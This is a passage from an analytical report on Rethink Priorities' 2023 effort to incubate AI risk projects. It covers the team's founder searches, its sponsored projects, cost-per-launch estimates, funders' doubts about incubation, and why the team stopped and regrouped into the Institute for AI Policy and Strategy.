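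The pilot was due to last four to six months from January 2024. Snodin said it would start with about $65,000. According to the Manifund proposal, Rethink Priorities had guaranteed up to $50,000 for salaries and support for up to four months. The proposal requested a separate $25,000 for venues, logistics and contractors.

Araujo provided that $25,000 through Manifund. By then he and Kraprayoon had moved to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that had grown out of Rethink Priorities' AI governance department, but they would continue to advise the founders. Araujo, who had helped create the project, argued that it worked in a neglected area and that others could learn from it, because nobody else working on existential risk had paired founders through formal hiring and then given them dedicated support. He disclosed that the idea had come from his former team and that he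 would help govern the project.

The students' project may have become the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which Rethink Priorities supported in 2024. Open Philanthropy's *The Vista Institute for AI Policy* describes Vista as an academic field-building organization concerned with AI law and policy. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $846,265 for it. Vista's legal focus would suit Saxena, but the connection is unconfirmed. Vista could instead have come from a separate proposal to attract legal talent to AI policy, which the team was preparing in December 2023.

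### Created and sponsored projects

On its incubation page, Rethink Priorities claimed a "track record of success in launching and/or supporting" projects and gave four examples: Condor Camp, Successif, Epoch and the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). The first two came from the team, while Epoch and ERA had outside leaders. Epoch studies trends in AI, and ERA ran a summer research fellowship in Cambridge.

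| Project | Origin | Role of Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp | Araujo's research | Staff founded and ran it; later sponsored it |
| Pathfinder, later Successif | Snodin and Boine | Staff cofounded it; Special Projects supported it |
| AI advocacy project | The team's research | Staff ran it |
| US policy careers project | The team's research | Recruited the founders, guaranteed initial money and sponsored it |
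| Epoch | Outside leaders | Helped launch it and sponsored it |
| Existential Risk Alliance | Outside leaders | Sponsored it |

Sponsorship could still make a large difference. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said Special Projects had saved Epoch hundreds of hours of work and that its recent hiring rounds would have been impossible without the help. Epoch's success is evidence for the value of good administration, but little evidence of whether the team could choose ideas or find founders.

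The sponsorship work continued after the team turned away from incubation. According to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, the Special Projects team had supported 15 projects by the end of 2025, and these had spent a total of $19.7 million. Epoch and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that Rethink Priorities had also sponsored, had left by then. Fees for new projects typically started at 14%.

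## What the work produced, what it cost and why it stopped

The team began its 2023 incubation work with about 300 ideas and ended with one pair of founders, who were due to start in January 2024. Rethink Priorities put about 2.5 full-time-equivalent (FTE) years into this work between 1 April and 1 December, according to Snodin.

The figure of 2.5 FTE-years fits the staffing he described. Three team members worked for eight months, Araujo worked for about seven, and one person from Special Projects joined for the last four. That comes to about 2.9 FTE-years, or 2.5 without the 0.4 spent on the AI advocacy project that the team ran itself.

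Snodin estimated, very roughly, that five full-time people with similar skills would launch two projects a year. He based this on one project from 2.5 FTE-years of work, or 0.4 projects per FTE-year, and that project had not yet launched when he published the estimate. He gave no range. If launches happen at random around a steady average, one launch from 2.5 FTE-years gives a 95% confidence interval, for a team of five, of one launch every 20 years to 11 a year.

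A second year might have gone better, because the team had already built its list of ideas and taken three others as far as founder search. But the 2.5 FTE-years exclude the months of planning before April and the support the founders would need after December.

### An estimate of the cost per launch

Snodin gave no total cost in dollars. The following estimate uses the team's average cost in 2022, about $13,230 per FTE-month including operations, based on Rethink Priorities' figures.

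| Item | Calculation | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 30 FTE-months at $13,230 | $397,000 |
| Starting pot for the project | Snodin's figure | $65,000 |
| One launch | | $462,000 |

If the advocacy project counts as a second launch, its extra staff time raises the total cost to about $525,000, but the cost per project falls to about $263,000.

One launch probably cost more than the table suggests but less than $1.1 million. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $11.4 million in 2023, with 10% of it, or roughly $1.1 million, going to existential security. That sum also covered Zhang's separate research and the planning at the start of the year, so it overstates the cost of one launch.

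### Results against the published goals

In May the team had published four targets.

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Five detailed project memos by the end of June | Snodin gave no count |
| One promising project launched by the end of October | Founders due to start in early January |
| One piece of strategic research by the end of October | The team dropped this goal in June |
| 11 public outputs by the end of the year | Snodin named two and expected a third soon |

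The team's two public outputs were the list of 20 ideas and a proposal for a group to plan for AI crises. It also planned to publish a proposal for attracting legal talent to AI policy. Snodin wrote that the team had either fallen behind on its goals other than the launch or given them lower priority, but did not say which.

The launch date also slipped more than once. According to Manifund's *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team research fellow hire* (2023), the team was by then aiming for the end of November. It had found at least two ideas it was excited to help launch and wanted a temporary researcher to help find more.

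Snodin thought the goals had been quite ambitious, and said the slow progress had only slightly or moderately lowered his opinion of the team's ability to do this kind of work. He said finding good projects had been harder than expected. The researchers spent many hours on ideas they rejected, and the good ones also needed much more work before anyone could be fairly confident in them. He considered this a minor reason for stopping. The three more important reasons he gave were the funding, the difficulty of incubating AI projects, and the supply of founders.

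### Funders' doubts

The team already knew money was short. In May, Rethink Priorities had called funding the main obstacle to hiring, though it still hoped to expand the team significantly later that year. By December, Snodin had found that funders had higher standards than he had expected, even after allowing for the FTX collapse, and took longer to answer applications. They were also much more skeptical about incubation than he had realized.

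This affected more than the team's own salaries. When money is scarce, a new project is worth less to the field because it competes with existing ones for the same grants. Slow decisions also do the most harm to new projects with little cash. When Araujo gave a grant to the policy careers project, for example, he wrote on Manifund that other grantmakers could not provide money before the January start and that Rethink Priorities had limited capacity to pay for all of it.

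The funders Snodin spoke to did not claim to have thought deeply about incubation, but they weren't sure that the field needed more projects rather than better versions of the ones it had. They also wondered whether founders do well with other people's ideas. They thought the team's experience was not especially suited to incubation, and that if the hard part was finding excellent founders, it was unclear why this team would be good at it.

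Snodin's advice to future incubators partly supports them. His ideal team would have a lot of experience incubating or founding successful projects, strong expertise and contacts in its field, excellent access to money, and a proven ability to pick good founders. His team had little of this, apart from the founding of Condor Camp and Pathfinder, and Wildeford's advice. He often suggested that people who wanted to start an incubator first get more experience founding things themselves.

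Funders were still willing to pay for work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support April 2024* (2024) records a grant of $828,049 to the think tank that two of the team's members had joined, and refers to earlier support in January. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* records a separate recommended grant of $2,916,898. A major funder was therefore supporting AI policy research by some of the same people within weeks of Snodin's post, which suggests that the team's difficulty had at least as much to do with incubation as with a general lack of money. Snodin also acknowledged that the team had not tried every possible source of funding before deciding to stop.

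### Why AI projects were harder to incubate

Snodin still thought the June decision to work only on AI was right, but it had made the team's job harder. Most of the AI projects the team considered had no product to sell and no quick way to tell whether they were working, so ordinary startup experience was less useful. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it. They also needed a strong personal motivation to reduce extreme risks, because a badly run project could easily do harm. Relative to others in the field, the team knew less about AI risk than about subjects such as civilizational resilience.

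The team's one completed founder search only partly fits this account. Rethink Priorities' (2023) advertisement listed motivation to reduce extreme risks from AI as essential, but familiarity with AI governance or US policy only as desirable. The founders it chose came from a student charity and from climate and nuclear law, so the team was willing to accept people from outside the field, at least for a project about careers. The pilot that would test this decision had not yet begun.

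Snodin also noticed that many of the AI ideas did not really need a new organization. A new research agenda, for example, needs a research group willing to take it up. An anonymous reader agreed and added that larger think tanks can probably start projects more effectively. They already have staff, money, contacts and a reputation, which a small founding team has to gather for itself. The reader suggested bringing an incubator's skills into such organizations. Both Snodin and the reader had little confidence in their views.

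The team's results partly support this argument. The advocacy project started in June, the same month the team chose to work on AI, because team staff could run it. The careers project took until January and needed founders, a committee and a separate grant. But a think tank can only take on work that fits its purpose and its managers' priorities. The reader also did not explain who would start the projects that no existing organization wanted.

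### The supply of founders

Snodin was least sure about his third reason. For the careers project, the team found few candidates with the skills it most wanted, such as thorough knowledge of how US policy careers work. The careers charity 80,000 Hours and similar sources also had fewer compelling people to suggest than he had expected.

This was the team's only full, formal search, and the terms were not generous. Rethink Priorities offered a stipend equivalent to $54,000 to $78,000 a year before tax, guaranteed only for the pilot, and could not sponsor visas. Its junior, temporary research fellows earned $69,000 a year, Snodin told a reader on Manifund. An experienced founder could reasonably have turned the offer down, and Snodin recognized that the lack of financial security might have put off some of the best candidates. The results therefore cover only the potential founders who would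 accept a risky job at that salary.

Better evidence comes from an earlier attempt, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran from April 2020 to May 2021 with funding from Open Philanthropy. The project tested ways to help people start longtermist organizations. More than 250 current or possible entrepreneurs answered its survey, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship. After 40 more interviews, the organizers still estimated that between one and three dozen people had both backgrounds. They found hundreds of interested junior people but very few whom they would trust with an ambitious project.

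They also ran a part-time fellowship where 10 people spent 10 weeks developing their own ideas. Seven groups emerged, of which five applied for seed funding of up to $100,000 and three received offers. Only one person went ahead, with $53,000 for six months of research into practical ways to protect life and improve productivity. The whole project used about two FTE-years and $300,000, so its yield was close to that of Snodin's team. However, a research grant to one person is a smaller result than a new organization.

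The project's last experiment addressed the funders' doubt about giving ideas to founders. The organizers chose 15 ideas, looked for a respected adviser for each, and contacted about 50 possible founders. Nine in ten replied and 24% applied, so plenty of people were willing to work on somebody else's idea. But only one idea got as far as having its adviser assess candidates. For the other 14, either the adviser lost enthusiasm or the idea needed more development or support than the project could provide. This matches Snodin's experience of ideas that looked good at first but then needed a lot of work.

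One commenter, An1lam, rejected the conclusion about founders, arguing that nobody would need a program to produce experienced longtermist entrepreneurs if there were already many of them. An1lam added that people who had built successful organizations in effective altruism had often never founded one before, and that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had also begun when there were fewer entrepreneurs to choose from. An1lam thought the project should have taken more risks on junior people and worried that its findings would discourage them.

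One of the project's organizers replied that they largely agreed. They had meant that few people were ready to found a substantial organization immediately, so they favored programs that would give people experience. According to another reply, founders in AI safety or biosecurity did need expertise, because they couldn't learn everything on the job and a failure might do serious damage. Dropbox's founders, by contrast, could gain expertise by building the product, since nobody was yet an expert in storing files online, and little would have happened if they had failed.

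An1lam's objection applies to Snodin's search too. The team looked for people who already had the right knowledge, and it never tried a training program like Charity Entrepreneurship's for groups of possible founders. Together, the two efforts are fairly good evidence that experienced founders were rare in this field, but much weaker evidence about how many people could have become good founders with training and a secure salary.

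### The end of the team

From December 2023, the team no longer looked for outside founders by default. Snodin wrote that it would consider other ways to support important projects, such as running them inside Rethink Priorities, while it decided what to do next. He was also leaving his role but said this had not caused the change.

The plan to run projects in-house does not seem to have lasted long. When a reader asked why Rethink Priorities no longer listed any staff under existential security or AI governance, it replied that people from both groups now worked "under a new banner". The reply did not name it, but it was almost certainly the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Araujo and Kraprayoon already worked there when Araujo made his grant to the careers project, before the project began in January. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* mentions work planned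 for 2024, which also suggests that IAPS launched in late 2023.

The regrouping resembled the option Zhang had considered a year earlier, when the team thought about merging with its AI governance colleagues. The institute began with teams on AI regulation, on the governance of computing power, and on international governance and China. It also aimed to bring more people into AI governance, but it had no team for starting new organizations. It has its own name and research agenda, though according to IAPS's *Governance* it remains a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities and answers to the same board.

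Rethink Priorities continued to help new projects through its Special Projects team, which supported 11 outside organizations and initiatives in 2023. These spent $5.1 million between them, so supporting other people's organizations was already a far larger activity than creating new ones. Rethink Priorities told the same reader that it was supporting more than 50 people on AI projects in this way.

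### A later search for neglected projects

Rethink Priorities later looked again for missing AI projects, commissioning Michael Dickens, an independent writer, to review the field and find neglected work. The organization wrote the executive summary, whose opening heading links this kind of research to "incubating new projects". The rest of the report gives Dickens's own views.

The team had scored a long list of ideas from every area. Dickens, who spent three months on the report, first chose two areas where he thought he could find something useful, advocacy about AI risk and the effects of advanced AI on animals, and looked for projects only there. His four main recommendations were to talk to policymakers about existential risk from AI, draft legislation on it, persuade companies to train AI models to be more considerate of animals, and develop plans for animal welfare after AI has transformed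 society.

The team's own in-house project had also been in advocacy. According to the summary, quick estimates suggest that putting AI safety ideas into practice receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens warned that he had no background in policy and that important work might be happening without his knowledge, a problem Snodin's team had also run into.

The report shows that Rethink Priorities was interested in finding new projects again, but not that it had gone back to recruiting founders. AI strategy, which Davis listed among its new initiatives, was a team within Rethink Priorities.

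### Whether funding improved

In December 2023, Snodin predicted that funding for projects on existential risk from AI would improve significantly in roughly one to two years. He thought a team that spent that time gaining experience could then be in a very good position to start new organizations.

Dickens later found that grantmakers were already looking for neglected directions in technical research, and listed recent calls for proposals from the UK AI Security Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. He still considered advocacy badly underfunded, so an incubator with ideas like the team's might not have benefited much from this interest.

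Interest in starting projects continued. When Snodin published his reflections, a reader from Impact Academy replied that the organization was already running an incubation pilot. Chen later introduced Surplus, his new incubator for software projects in effective altruism and AI safety, in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. He had questioned the team's founder-in-residence plan in 2023, so he evidently objected to that model and not to incubation in general. Software projects also avoid one difficulty Snodin described, because founders can quickly learn whether a program works by giving it to users.

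Some grantmakers have taken on part of the work themselves. On the blog Secret Third Thing, a grantmaker working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI listed ten AI safety projects they liked. Snodin had told the reader from Impact Academy that active grantmaking of this kind was "a bit like incubation". A grantmaker who proposes a project can also pay for it, which his team could rarely do.

These examples suggest that Snodin was right to expect funding to improve. They don't include total funding before and after his prediction, so they don't show whether it improved as much as he expected. They also don't show whether funders have become less skeptical of a team that picks the idea first and then looks for someone to carry it out.
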